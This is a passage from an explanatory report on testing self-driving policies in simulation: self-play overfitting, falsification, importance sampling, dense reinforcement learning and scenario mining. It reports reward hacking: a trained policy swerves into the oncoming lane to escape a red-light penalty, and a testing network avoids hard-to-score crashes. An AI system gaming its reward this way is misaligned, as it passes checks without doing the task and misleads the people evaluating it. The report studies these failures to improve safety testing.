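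The test measures how well careful copies of one policy drive among each other in a simulator whose physics they trained on. This is useful for anyone who wants reliable background traffic in a simulator, but it does not estimate the crash rate on real roads. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues themselves say that claims about the physical world must wait until someone has transferred such a policy to it.

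The Waymax results show how much the policy's collision rate depends on its surroundings. The policy had five avoidable collisions in 44,097 scenes of eight seconds each. That is 98 hours of driving, or about one collision every 20 hours, which is several thousand times the rate in self-play. The comparison is rough, because Waymax scenes start the policy in situations that its own driving did not lead to, and some scenes contain perception errors. But both rates are for the same policy, and five is the most favourable count of its Waymax collisions.

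When real mistakes become this rare, programming errors can account for most of the recorded failures. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that the simulator recorded many cars as leaving the road when they touched gaps between neighbouring lanes. These gaps, some less than a millimetre wide, existed only because of rounding errors in the map files. The team had to train policies to a very high standard, watch the remaining crashes, fix the bugs and start again. Each round improved both the training and the benchmark scores.

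### Overfitting to copies of the same driver

In Go, a strategy that no opponent can beat is safe against everyone. Driving is different because it is partly cooperative, and many conventions work as long as all drivers share one. Suppose every copy of a policy lets cars from the side road go first. The copies never crash into each other, so self-play doesn't correct the convention. A human who expects the main road to have priority may then get stuck at the junction or crash.

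Results from self-play traffic can't reveal this problem. For example, *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) reported that when one shared policy controlled the agents in 10,000 unseen Waymo scenes, they reached 99.8% of their goals, with collisions and road departures together below 0.8%.

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested a self-play policy among drivers unlike those it had trained with. Their test suite, BehaviorBench, runs on PufferDrive, an open-source simulator that represents traffic as objects, much as Gigaflow does, and computes about 9,000 times as many steps per second as nuPlan's simulator. They trained the policy for 100 billion agent steps, with a standard reward for reaching the goal without colliding or leaving the road, and periodically tested it on 1,000 busy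 scenes from Waymo's recordings. The policy caused almost no collisions when driving among copies of itself, but about ten times as many among IDM cars, and the rate with IDM cars did not fall steadily as training went on. Adding reward terms for comfort and lane-keeping widened the gap.

BehaviorBench also gives an overall score out of 100. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. The table compares the self-play policy with PDM, a planner that uses hand-written rules.

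| Planner | Among copies of the self-play policy | Among IDM cars | Among cars that imitate humans | Among replayed human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 46.7 | 48.5 | 38.8 |
| PDM | 29.1 | 24.0 | 30.4 | 20.6 |

These scores are weaker evidence of overfitting than the collision rates. The self-play policy loses 22% of its score when IDM cars replace its copies, but PDM, which never trained with other drivers, also loses 17%, so IDM traffic seems to be harder for both. Replayed drivers are harder still, partly because they follow their recorded paths regardless of other cars and can hit one that is in the way. The self-play policy also beats PDM in every column, so it has learned something about busy traffic that carries over to other kinds of drivers.

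Distelzweig and colleagues did not test Gigaflow's policy, and their simulator had no traffic lights or stop signs. Their finding applies to self-play with a fixed reward, and they regard Gigaflow's varied rewards as a promising but resource-intensive way to avoid the problem.

### Exploiting errors in the simulator

A policy can raise its reward by driving better or by exploiting a mistake in the code that computes the reward, and reinforcement learning does not distinguish between the two. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), at the University of Tartu in Estonia, encountered this problem when they tried to reproduce Gigaflow's approach. Their paper, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, describes two policies they trained in a modified PufferDrive on a detailed map of Tartu, where they eventually want to run one in a real car.

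Their simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane that enters the junction, with a penalty for crossing it. The line did not extend across the oncoming lane, so one policy learned to swerve into that lane and drive around the line without a penalty. Sisask and colleagues examined 110 of the policy's red-light violations in CARLA and found this manoeuvre in 16% of them. Most of the rest occurred because CARLA, unlike their simulator, also penalises a car that has crossed the line but has not fully entered the junction when the light turns red.

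The reward settings made the trick worthwhile. In these tests, the penalty for crossing the red line was 1 point, while the penalty for driving the wrong way was at most about 0.025 points per tenth of a second. A car that spent two seconds in the oncoming lane would therefore lose no more than about half a point, and it would not have to wait. Sisask and colleagues suggest an extra penalty for driving through the junction itself on red. They have no explanation for why Gigaflow's policy ran very few red lights, even though its simulator apparently modelled them in much the same way.

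Errors in the physics had similar effects. Early policies took sharp bends at impossible speeds because the simulator did not limit tyre grip. The researchers added a friction limit, so a car that enters a bend too fast now runs wide.

Sisask and colleagues discovered another dependence on the simulator only when they moved the policies to CARLA, where the controls respond in a more complicated way. The cars steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress. They remedied this with domain randomisation, which means varying a simulator's uncertain properties during training so that the policy does not depend on one setting. They multiplied each car's steering and acceleration commands by hidden factors between 0.9 and 1.1. With this change, the policy that was better at completing routes covered 67% to 84% of the distance, depending on the set of routes.

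The Tartu policies also developed their own rules about who goes first. In 63 staged encounters between a car on the main road and one on a side road, the cars never collided, but the main-road car gave way 59% of the time. When the researchers hid the side road's yield line, the outcome changed in only one encounter. The reward had no term for yielding, so training did not directly encourage the policy to use the line.

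The Tartu policies got CARLA driving scores of 17 to 30, far below Gigaflow's 92 to 99. This suggests that the general recipe is not enough to reproduce Gigaflow's results. It does not show that those results were wrong, because the Tartu networks were about a tenth of the size and trained on far less driving.

### Varied rewards, human data and other road users

One remedy for overfitting is reward conditioning, which Gigaflow already uses. In the Tartu training runs, drivers with a collision weight below 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, were involved in 49% of collisions, although fewer than one in five random pairs of drivers would include such a driver. These careless drivers therefore create many of the dangerous encounters that the shared policy needs to learn from.

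It is less clear how much reward conditioning improves the finished policy. Gigaflow's policy collided in 0.43% of Waymax scenes, but the better Tartu policy, which also trained with varied rewards, collided in 2.2%, so reward conditioning alone can't explain Gigaflow's result. Distelzweig and colleagues measured the effect of conditioning on realism, using a Waymo score from 0 to 1 for how closely simulated traffic matches recorded traffic. Their conditioned drivers scored 0.65 to 0.68, compared with 0.64 for the plain self-play policy and 0.80 for the recordings. The conditioned drivers also had a more detailed reward, so conditioning may not be the cause of this small gain.

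Human driving data gives a clearer improvement. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving. They then trained a new policy by self-play, with a penalty for straying from the imitator. For each situation, the penalty is proportional to

D = Σₐ τ(a) log(τ(a)/π(a)),

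where τ(a) is the probability that the imitator takes action a, and π(a) is the probability that the policy does. Suppose the imitator brakes with probability 0.9 and otherwise drives on. D is zero if the policy does the same, about 0.37 if it brakes half the time, and about 1.76 if it brakes with probability 0.1. The policy can still depart from human habits, but only where the reward makes it worthwhile.

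In 10,000 unseen scenes with replayed human traffic, plain self-play caused a collision in 2.1% of cases. With 30 minutes of human data the rate fell to 0.7%, and with three hours to 0.6%. Thirty hours did not lower it further. Crashes also became milder. The share with a change in speed above 15 mph fell from 23.3% to 2.0%, though the 2.0% is based on very few crashes. Realism rose from 0.680 to 0.725. However, the rate of leaving the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4% with 30 minutes of data. In the 200 hardest scenes, the policies with human data still caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of cases.

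The imitated drivers and the replayed drivers came from the same Waymo dataset, so this test may overstate how well the method works. Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies directly against replayed traffic. These policies caused even fewer collisions with replayed drivers, 0.2% to 0.3%. But they collided with copies of themselves in 0.8% to 1.2% of cases, compared with 0.2% for self-play with 30 minutes of human data. Evidently, policies trained without self-play can also overfit to their training traffic.

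More human data can serve the same purpose. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) tied self-play to a model trained on Waymo's full training set, which raised realism from 0.710 to 0.741 but barely changed the collision rate.

*SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead varies the kinds of road user. Vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians all learn by self-play, each with their own rewards and way of moving. The comparison policy trained with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists. On InterPlan, a set of 80 difficult scenes with hazards such as jaywalkers and roadworks, training with all three kinds of learning road user raised the score from 54.19 to 67.50. On a larger set of 335 scenes, the gain was smaller, from 66.65 to 70.14.

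*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) added scripted traffic to self-play, including IDM cars, crashed vehicles, roadworks and jaywalkers. Its policy scored 70.87 on the 80 InterPlan scenes, while the plain self-play policy of Distelzweig and colleagues scored 42.1. The TerraZero policy also slightly beat Gigaflow on nuPlan, 94.19 to 93.8. But InterPlan uses IDM cars too, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that its scenes resemble ones their policy was trained on. Training on likely hazards is sensible, but it makes the score a poor guide to how the policy would handle unfamiliar traffic.

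### Testing on unfamiliar traffic and physics

Developers can check for these problems by keeping at least one traffic model and one version of the physics out of training. They then run the trained policy from the same starting scenes among copies of itself, among drivers from the held-out traffic model, and under the held-out physics. They should compare at-fault collision rates as well as overall scores. They should also run a simple rule-based planner through the same scenes to see whether the new conditions are harder for other planners too.

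A gap as large as the one in BehaviorBench is easy to find. If a policy causes collisions in 0.1% of scenes with copies of itself and 1% of scenes with other drivers, running 1,000 scenes of each kind would produce about one collision with copies and ten with other drivers. Smaller gaps require many more scenes. A developer would need more than 20,000 of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%. A fast simulator can run that many, but somebody also has to watch the collisions, as the Gigaflow team did, to separate the policy's mistakes from the simulator's.

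For the physics, a second simulator is a better test than a wider range of settings in the first, because developers only vary the properties they already suspect. The Tartu researchers found their steering problem by moving to CARLA. Once they changed the training to fix it, CARLA was no longer an independent test of steering. Similarly, if a policy fails against a traffic model and developers add that model to training, they need a new traffic model for the next test.

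## Searching a simulator for failures and estimating how often they occur

A failure that happens once in a million ordinary scenes will probably not turn up in a test of 20,000. Testers can look for it more directly by choosing the events the system faces, such as how hard the car in front brakes or when a pedestrian steps into the road. The adversary that beat KataGo was a search of this kind. As with the staged school-bus encounters, testers then have to calculate how often the failure would occur in ordinary use.

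### Three tasks

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks. In all three, testers treat the system under test as a black box, running it without analysing how it works inside. In the survey's notation, the disturbance x is the whole sequence of things the system does not control, such as the movements of other road users and the noise in each sensor reading. The simulator computes the outcome f(x), and ψ is the safety requirement. The disturbance model p(x) is the probability distribution that testers assume for x.

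- Falsification is the search for any failure: find an x such that f(x) violates ψ.
- Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the failure with the highest probability: maximise p(x) over all x such that f(x) violates ψ.
- Failure probability estimation asks how often failures occur: compute P = E[I(x)] for x drawn from p, where I(x) is 1 if f(x) violates ψ and 0 otherwise.

Falsification needs no disturbance model, so it can start as soon as a simulator exists. It can use optimisation, path planning or reinforcement learning. The most likely failure is a sensible one to fix first, and adaptive stress testing is the usual way to find it. But its probability is a poor measure of overall safety, because a system with one fairly likely failure can be safer than a system with thousands of slightly less likely ones. A safety claim requires an estimate of the overall probability of failure, P, from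 importance sampling or multilevel splitting.

### Searching for any failure

When failures are rare, most runs in a random search don't find one. Testers therefore define a function c(x) that measures how far each run was from failure, and look for disturbances that lower it. For collisions, c(x) is usually the miss distance, the smallest gap between the system and anything it could hit.

For more complicated requirements, engineers can write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, and compute a margin called robustness. Corso and colleagues give the example of a rule that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. At each moment, the margin in feet is the larger of the horizontal distance minus 500 and the vertical distance minus 100. The robustness is the lowest margin during the flight. If the margin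 is lowest when the aircraft are 450 feet apart horizontally and 120 feet apart vertically, the robustness is 20. A negative value means the aircraft violated the rule. Engineers can use robustness in the search to distinguish a near miss from a comfortable pass, although in this example the horizontal distance may largely determine the margin because it varies far more than the vertical distance.

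The choice of algorithm depends largely on what the simulator allows. Optimisers need only the final cost of each run, c. Simulated annealing, for example, makes a random change to the disturbance x to get x′. It keeps x′ if the cost falls, and otherwise keeps it with probability exp(−β(c(x′) − c(x))). If the cost is the miss distance in metres and β = 1, it would accept an increase of 2 metres about 14% of the time, which lets the search escape a local minimum. The drawback is that the number of possible disturbance sequences grows exponentially with their length.

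If the simulator can return to an earlier state, a path planner can save time by branching from promising states instead of restarting every run from the beginning. Reinforcement learning trains a policy that chooses the next disturbance based on the current state, so it handles long sequences and random events better. But it usually needs many more simulations, and training can be unstable.

### Adaptive stress testing

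Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for a likely crash. A search that only lowers the miss distance may find a crash that needs a very unlikely series of coincidences. At each step, the search policy receives the reward log p(xₜ | sₜ), the logarithm of the probability of disturbance xₜ in state sₜ. It also receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the total reward over a failing run is the log-probability of the whole sequence of disturbances.

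Suppose that each disturbance is an independent standard normal variable, so that a disturbance of size x lowers the log-probability by x²/2 compared with no disturbance. One disturbance of size 4 lowers it by 8, while four of size 1.5 lower it by only 4.5 in total. A crash that needs the four smaller disturbances is therefore e³·⁵, or about 33, times as likely as a crash that needs the single large one, so the policy would select the smaller disturbances.

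A likely crash can still be uninformative, for instance if a pedestrian walks into a stationary car. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) addresses this by adding Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of safe driving, to the reward. In a scenario with a car and pedestrians, adaptive stress testing with the augmented reward was better at finding relevant failures than an existing version of the method.

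Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) point out in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that adaptive stress testing and other falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure. The adversaries trained against KataGo similarly kept returning to rings of stones.

### Importance sampling

To estimate P, testers can sample dangerous events more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards. Suppose a broken lamp appears in half of the staged school-bus encounters but in only one in a thousand on real roads. Each failure with a broken lamp then counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a failure.

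For the general case, let q(x) be the distribution that the testers sample from. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the failure probability unchanged:

P = ∫ I(x) p(x) dx = ∫ I(x) w(x) q(x) dx, where w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

The second integral is the average of I(x)w(x) when x comes from q. Testers can therefore draw N samples from q and compute

P̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ).

This estimate has the correct expected value as long as q(x) is above zero at every failure where p(x) is above zero. Its variance depends on how well q matches the failures. The ideal choice is q(x) = I(x)p(x)/P, which samples only failures, in proportion to their real probabilities. Every weight would then equal P, so a single sample would give the exact answer. Nobody can use this distribution directly, because it contains the unknown P, but a good q should resemble it.

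For example, suppose a system is subject to one standard normal disturbance, x, and fails when x exceeds 4.75. The true failure probability, P, is 1.02 × 10⁻⁶. With plain sampling, the relative variance of an estimate from N samples is (1 − P)/(NP). For a standard error of 10% of P, this must equal 0.01, so N is about 98 million.

Now draw the samples from a normal distribution centred at 4.75, with the same spread. Half of them fail. The weight is

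w(x) = exp(−x²/2) / exp(−(x − 4.75)²/2) = exp(11.28 − 4.75x).

A failure at exactly 4.75 counts as about 1/79,000 of a failure, and one at 5.75 counts 1/116 as much. The variance depends on the average of I(x)w(x)², which is e^(4.75²) times the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 9.5, or 6.6 × 10⁻¹². Dividing by P² and subtracting 1 gives a relative variance of about 5.4 per sample, so a 10% standard error takes about 540 samples. Plain sampling needs roughly 180,000 times as many.

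### A narrow interval around the wrong answer

Suppose the real disturbances have a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1. The failure threshold is then 4.75/1.1 = 4.32 standard deviations away, so the true failure probability is 7.9 in a million. A 10% error in the spread therefore makes the true probability nearly eight times the modelled value.

The 540 simulations don't reveal this. Their weights still come from the old disturbance model, so the estimate stays near 1.02 in a million, with a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 1.2. Taking a hundred times as many samples would shrink the interval to a tenth of its width, but it would still surround the same wrong number. Plain sampling from the wrong model would produce the same error, but would take 98 million runs instead of 540.

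If the testers learn the correct spread, they can still use the same 540 runs by recomputing the weights, which gives the right answer with a standard error of about 9%. They can also check how much the result depends on the disturbance model without running more simulations, by recomputing the estimate with several models that fit the recorded data about equally well and reporting the range.

If disturbances are normally distributed, about 400 recorded ones would usually be enough to detect a spread 10% too wide. But normality is hard to check in the tail, where it matters. The largest of 1,000 standard normal values is typically about 3.2, so the probability beyond 4.75 is an extrapolation. There is also reason to suspect that driving models are too narrow. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*,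 note that simple rules such as the Intelligent Driver Model reproduce overall traffic patterns but do not capture well how much individual drivers vary.

### Multilevel splitting and long sequences

In the worked example it was obvious where to centre the new distribution. Multilevel splitting does not require testers to choose one. It breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps, using cost thresholds that get closer and closer to failure. The failure probability is then a product:

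P = P(c < ε₁) × P(c < ε₂ | c < ε₁) × … × P(c < ε_K | c < ε_{K−1}).

In the example, the levels could be x above 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75. A sample that has passed one level has about a one-in-ten chance of passing the next, and six such steps give one in a million. The algorithm draws n samples, keeps the roughly one-tenth that pass the first level, and copies them until there are n again. It then spreads the copies out by making small random changes to each, chosen so that the copies still follow p(x) restricted to values above the level. It repeats these steps with each next level until it reaches the failure threshold.

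If the samples at each level were independent, the relative variance would be about 6 × 9/n. A 10% standard error would then take 5,400 samples per level, or about 32,000 in all, and more if each copy needs several random changes. This is many more than 540 but far fewer than 98 million. The method depends on a score that falls gradually as a run approaches failure. It could easily miss a crash that follows a sudden sensor fault with no near miss before it.

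Importance sampling is difficult with long sequences because the weight of a run is the product of the weights at every step. If testers shift a normal disturbance by half a standard deviation at each of 100 steps, which is ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, the variance of the weights is about e²⁵, or 7 × 10¹⁰. If they shift it at only five of the steps, the variance is about 2.5. So it helps to shift the disturbance only at the few steps that most affect the outcome.

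Delecki and colleagues train a neural network to choose the distribution of the next disturbance from the current state. The network starts by matching the disturbance model, and training moves it towards sequences that lead to failures. Since almost all early runs are safe, the method temporarily gives partial credit to runs that come close to failing. In one test, a controller balanced a pendulum upright under random pushes. None of 200 plain runs failed, while the trained network found falls to both sides. Across four test problems, the method estimated the failure probability more accurately than plain sampling and earlier forms of importance sampling.

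### Dense reinforcement learning

In the best-known application to driving, from the University of Michigan, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the traffic around a self-driving car to make dangerous manoeuvres at well-chosen moments (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, 2023). In their initial simulator, the other vehicles drew their manoeuvres from distributions fitted to recorded human driving. Every tenth of a second, each vehicle changed lane or chose one of 31 accelerations.

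Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this task because of the curse of rarity. Dense reinforcement learning applies the filtering that Liu and Feng analysed. It removes the time steps when no manoeuvre by the other vehicles would noticeably change the chance of a crash, joins up the rest, and trains only on those. In a falsification test, a network controlled the eight nearest vehicles and received a reward of 20 for each crash. The filter discarded 99.3% of time steps, and the network learned to cause crashes. The same network made no progress when trained without the filter.

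Feng and colleagues gave the network much less freedom so that they could measure a crash rate. It sets only the probability ε that the most critical vehicle makes a particular hostile manoeuvre, and everything else follows the recorded distributions. Suppose a driver would cut in at a given moment with probability 0.0001, and the network raises this to 0.1. A run with the cut-in then gets a weight of 0.001 for that moment, while a run without it gets about 1.1. Because the network interferes at few moments, the product of the weights stays manageable.

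The training reward for this network is zero for a safe run and negative for a crash, with a larger penalty when the crash has a larger weight. This rewards making real dangers common in the test, which keeps their weights small. But the network can also avoid the penalty by never causing the crashes that are hard to evaluate. This seems to have happened when Feng and colleagues used the network to collect its own training data, and the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. They fixed the problem by collecting the data with a constant ε of 0.01.

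The table shows how many tests it takes to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence. Feng and colleagues calculated most of the figures for ordinary traffic from the crash rate, since running that many tests on a track would be impossible.

| Setting | Tests in ordinary simulated traffic | Tests in trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
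| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the two-lane highway, crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the trained traffic, but the number of tests needed fell only by a factor of 2,100 because the crashes had uneven weights. The 91,000 tests would have produced about 290 crashes, which together carried as much information as about 30 crashes of equal weight.

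### The track tests and the meaning of "unbiased"

In the track tests, a real Lincoln running the open-source driving system Autoware drove on an empty track among virtual vehicles. Henry Liu, who leads the Michigan group, calls this a "mixed reality testing environment" in Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing*. The car's motion and braking were real, but it received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so the tests did not check whether its sensors would detect real vehicles.

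The speed-up of about 100,000 times applies only to these track tests and depends on simplified traffic. With the full traffic model, each track would still have needed around 10,000 laps. Feng and colleagues considered this too many for a university group, so they replaced the model with randomised versions of the Intelligent Driver Model and a simple lane-changing rule. In the simulations with the full highway model, the speed-up was between about 900 and 2,300 times. It was about 1,000 times for a second driving system that had not been used to train the traffic.

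Feng and colleagues call their results unbiased, meaning that the estimate has the same expected value as one from their ordinary simulated traffic. They checked this by comparing 234 million ordinary tests with 3.15 million tests in trained traffic, and the rates for each type of crash agreed within the precision of the test. The method therefore reaches the simulator's estimate with fewer tests. The estimate's accuracy on real roads depends on the disturbance model, and the example of the 10% wider spread shows how large the error can be. Feng and colleagues argue that their ordinary traffic represents the real world because it comes from real driving data, but it covers only vehicle movements and road layouts, with no weather, debris or sensor faults.

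Later papers build on parts of this method. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to adapt the test environment to each vehicle. Lu, Wang and Feng (2025), in *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing*, use records of human crashes, which may help model the disturbances that are rarest in ordinary driving.

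### Screening cases with cheap models

Detailed simulators can take minutes to run one scene, so even an efficient search may be slow. A surrogate model can speed up the search by predicting a simulation's result from its settings without running it.

In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) trained a small neural network to predict how close a drone would come to two box-shaped obstacles. The network's input is ten numbers that describe the boxes. A generator proposes many random layouts, and the method uses the network's predictions to select varied layouts with a small predicted gap, then runs only those in the full simulator. On average, the drone came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle in 42% of the selected tests, compared with about 10% of the randomly generated ones.

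Training and validation used 2,716 full simulations of one straight flight. To avoid repeating these simulations for every mission, Shrinah and colleagues rotate and shift each new flight path until it lines up with the original. This matches the geometry, but a drone that has just turned a corner may react differently from one flying straight. The predictions were less reliable on missions with different kinds of flight path.

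A fast simulator can do the screening instead. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) paired fast simulators, which use exact positions and simple physics, with slower ones that model vehicles and their surroundings in more detail. They first ran 592 scenarios in both. The two simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another, but nearly always because the system passed in both. Only 1.7% of scenarios ended in failure in both. At most about a quarter of the failures in either simulator also occurred in the other, so a failure in the fast simulator was weak evidence of a failure in the slower one.

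SimFusion uses these paired runs to train a classifier that predicts whether the simulators will agree. An evolutionary search then creates new scenarios by combining and altering the most dangerous ones found so far. If the classifier's score for agreement is above 0.8, SimFusion runs the scenario in the faster simulator, and otherwise in the slower one. The table gives the average number of failures per run that the slower simulator confirmed, with the same search time for each method.

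| Scenario | Cheap simulator only | Expensive simulator only | Surrogate model | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing (3 hours) | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Car cutting in (2.5 hours) | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Highway lane change (6 hours) | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the slower simulator alone, while running that simulator 31% less often. The search times exclude the paired runs, which took 7.4 hours for one of the driving systems. Spreading those hours over six searches raises SimFusion's average time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds, still less than the surrogate's 99.

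The classifier seems to account for only part of the gains that Sorokin and colleagues attribute to it. SimFusion's lead shrank to 17% for one driving system and 22% for the other when they compared it with choosing between the two simulators at random. Most of the improvement over the more computationally demanding simulator therefore seems to come from simply including runs from the less demanding one.

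Low-fidelity runs also miss failures. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the low-fidelity simulator and ran them in the high-fidelity one, where 20% of the pedestrian scenarios and 16% of the lane-change scenarios failed. Missing these failures may be acceptable when the aim is to find many failures quickly, but it would make an estimate of the failure rate unreliable unless the testers correct the low-fidelity results with a sample of high-fidelity ones, for instance by using the low-fidelity results as control variates. The high-fidelity simulator is also an approximation, so the failures it confirms still need checking against reality.

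### Crashes that no driver could avoid

To screen out crashes that reveal nothing about the driving system, testers can ask whether any driver could have avoided them. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot*, start from the safe distances in RSS but assume instant reactions and maximum braking, so that the result is a physical limit. For two cars travelling in the same direction and braking equally hard, the smallest gap that avoids a collision is

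d = v_r²/(2a) − v_f²/(2a),

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars and a is their deceleration. Suppose the system under test drives at 20 metres per second, a car cuts in at 10 metres per second, and both can brake at 8 metres per second squared. The gap must be at least 25 − 6.25 = 18.75 metres. If the other car cuts in 10 metres ahead and brakes fully, braking alone can't prevent a collision. ScenePilot then checks whether there is time and room to steer away, and combines both checks into one score that falls below zero when a crash is unavoidable.

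ScenePilot trains its hostile drivers to raise the risk of a crash while keeping this score high enough. On SafeBench, a set of driving tests, its collision rate was 6.2 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods, and physically impossible situations remained rare. These avoidable crashes are more useful to an engineer because a better driving system could have prevented them.

A crash can pass this check and still be implausible. In one crash that Feng and colleagues generated, one car cut in, a second changed lane behind the system under test, and a third accelerated, boxing it in. Each manoeuvre is possible, but strangers would rarely coordinate like this. Testers should therefore also compute the probability of the whole sequence under the disturbance model and compare it with the probabilities of sequences from recorded traffic. When estimating a failure rate, they should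 keep unavoidable crashes unless the safety requirement excludes them, because some real crashes are unavoidable.

### Many copies of one failure

To see how often a search finds the same kind of failure, testers can describe each failure by a few features, such as speed, closest distance and hardest braking, and group similar failures into clusters. They can then report the number of clusters and how evenly the failures are spread among them.

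In the pedestrian scenario, SimFusion's failures covered 94% of the clusters found by any of the compared methods, while those from the expensive simulator alone covered 60%. But SimFusion's failures were spread less evenly, scoring 43% against the expensive simulator's 80% on a measure where 100% means equal numbers in every cluster. SimFusion therefore found more kinds of failure, but many of its 247 failures were near-duplicates.

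### A few dominant weights

In importance sampling, one failure with a huge weight can decide the whole estimate. The standard check is the effective sample size of the failures,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

If 1,000 failures have equal weights, n_eff is 1,000. If one of them weighs 1,000 times as much as each of the others, n_eff drops to about 4, and the estimate is little better than one based on four failures. In the worked example, the roughly 270 failures have an effective sample size of about 85, which is adequate.

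When the figure is low, testers should change q to sample the heavily weighted region more often. Corso and colleagues also describe methods that adjust q to limit the largest weights, or combine the result with a plain random sample to reduce the effect of a badly chosen q.

### Missed types of failure

The effective sample size gives no information about failures that the search never reached. Suppose the system in the worked example also fails when x is below −4.75, as a pendulum can fall to either side. The true failure probability doubles to about two in a million. But samples centred at 4.75 fall below −4.75 only about once in 10²¹ draws, so in practice the estimate stays at one in a million, with a narrow interval and a high effective sample size. The estimate is still mathematically unbiased, because a sample that did land there would have a weight of about 5 × 10¹⁴.

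One coverage measure is the size of the largest region of possible disturbances that contains no test. Such measures help with two or three variables but become impractical with many, because a grid with ten values for each of ten variables has 10 billion points. Repeating the search with different starting points, cost functions and algorithms is more practical. If each new search still finds new clusters of failures, more probably remain.

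A plain random sample from the disturbance model is also worth running, because it does not depend on which cases the search covered. If 100,000 plain runs contain no new type of failure, then by the rule of three all the missed types together have a probability below 3 in 100,000 per run, at 95% confidence. This limit is useful but still 30 times one in a million. Testers can also plant a known fault in a copy of the driving software and check whether the search finds it. A search that misses the planted fault would probably miss similar unknown faults.

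## Generating failure scenes from recorded data and world models

A search through simulated traffic usually produces paths for vehicles and pedestrians, but a driving system that works from camera images also needs images of them, which developers can get from recordings. They can search a fleet's recordings for dangerous events, alter ordinary recordings until something goes wrong, or generate the scene with a world model, a learned model that predicts how a scene develops, often as video or sensor data. Moving further from the original recording lets developers change more of the scene, but leaves less of it based on measurement.

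In an invented near miss, for example, a car is driving at 12 metres per second (27 mph) when a van pulls out 24 metres ahead and stops across the lane. The car covers 9.6 metres in the 0.8 seconds before it brakes. It then slows at 6 metres per second squared and stops after another 12 metres, 2.4 metres short of the van.

### Finding near misses in recordings

Mining means searching recorded drives for the few that matter. Xu, Lin and colleagues at Waymo describe one such search in *WOD-E2E* (2025). Their rules search labels that software had already attached to the recordings, such as detected objects and their tracks, for events like cut-ins, road debris and encounters with special vehicles. From one set of 6,391,012 miles, the rules selected 6,888 miles. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly 2,000 miles, which is 0.03% of the total. These miles contain rare and difficult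 situations of all kinds, only some of which are near misses.

Dashcams are another source. The Tokyo University of Agriculture and Technology holds more than 220,000 near-miss clips, according to *Case-based Reasoning Augmented Large Language Model Framework for Decision Making* (2025). Each covers about ten seconds before the critical moment and five seconds after it.

A mined event really happened, although the record of it is only as accurate as the sensors. But rules that rely on automatic labels can easily miss events in which the software never detected the object, which developers particularly want to find. The recording also shows only one outcome, in which the car stops short of the van, and not what would have happened if the car had swerved. Xu and colleagues partly make up for this by having experts score three possible five-second paths on a scale from 0 to 10, but the scores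 are judgements, and most of the paths were never driven.

### Reconstructing crashes

Real crashes provide the harmful outcomes that near misses lack, but often no well-instrumented car was there to record them. In those cases, engineers estimate the path of everyone involved from a written report or a video, then rebuild the crash in a simulator, where they can change any part of it. The reconstruction is based on the real outcome and any speeds and positions that the evidence establishes.

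*SAVeD* (2025), which presents a collection of crash and near-miss videos, notes that written reports often omit how the drivers behaved, what the driving software failed to perceive, and the time to collision. Video helps, but someone still has to estimate the speeds from the images. In the van example, an estimate 10% too high would put the car at 13.2 metres per second. With the same reaction time and braking, the reconstructed car would hit the van at 3.6 metres per second, turning a near miss into a crash. Underestimating the speed could similarly produce a reconstruction with no collision when there was a real crash.

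### Editing a recorded drive

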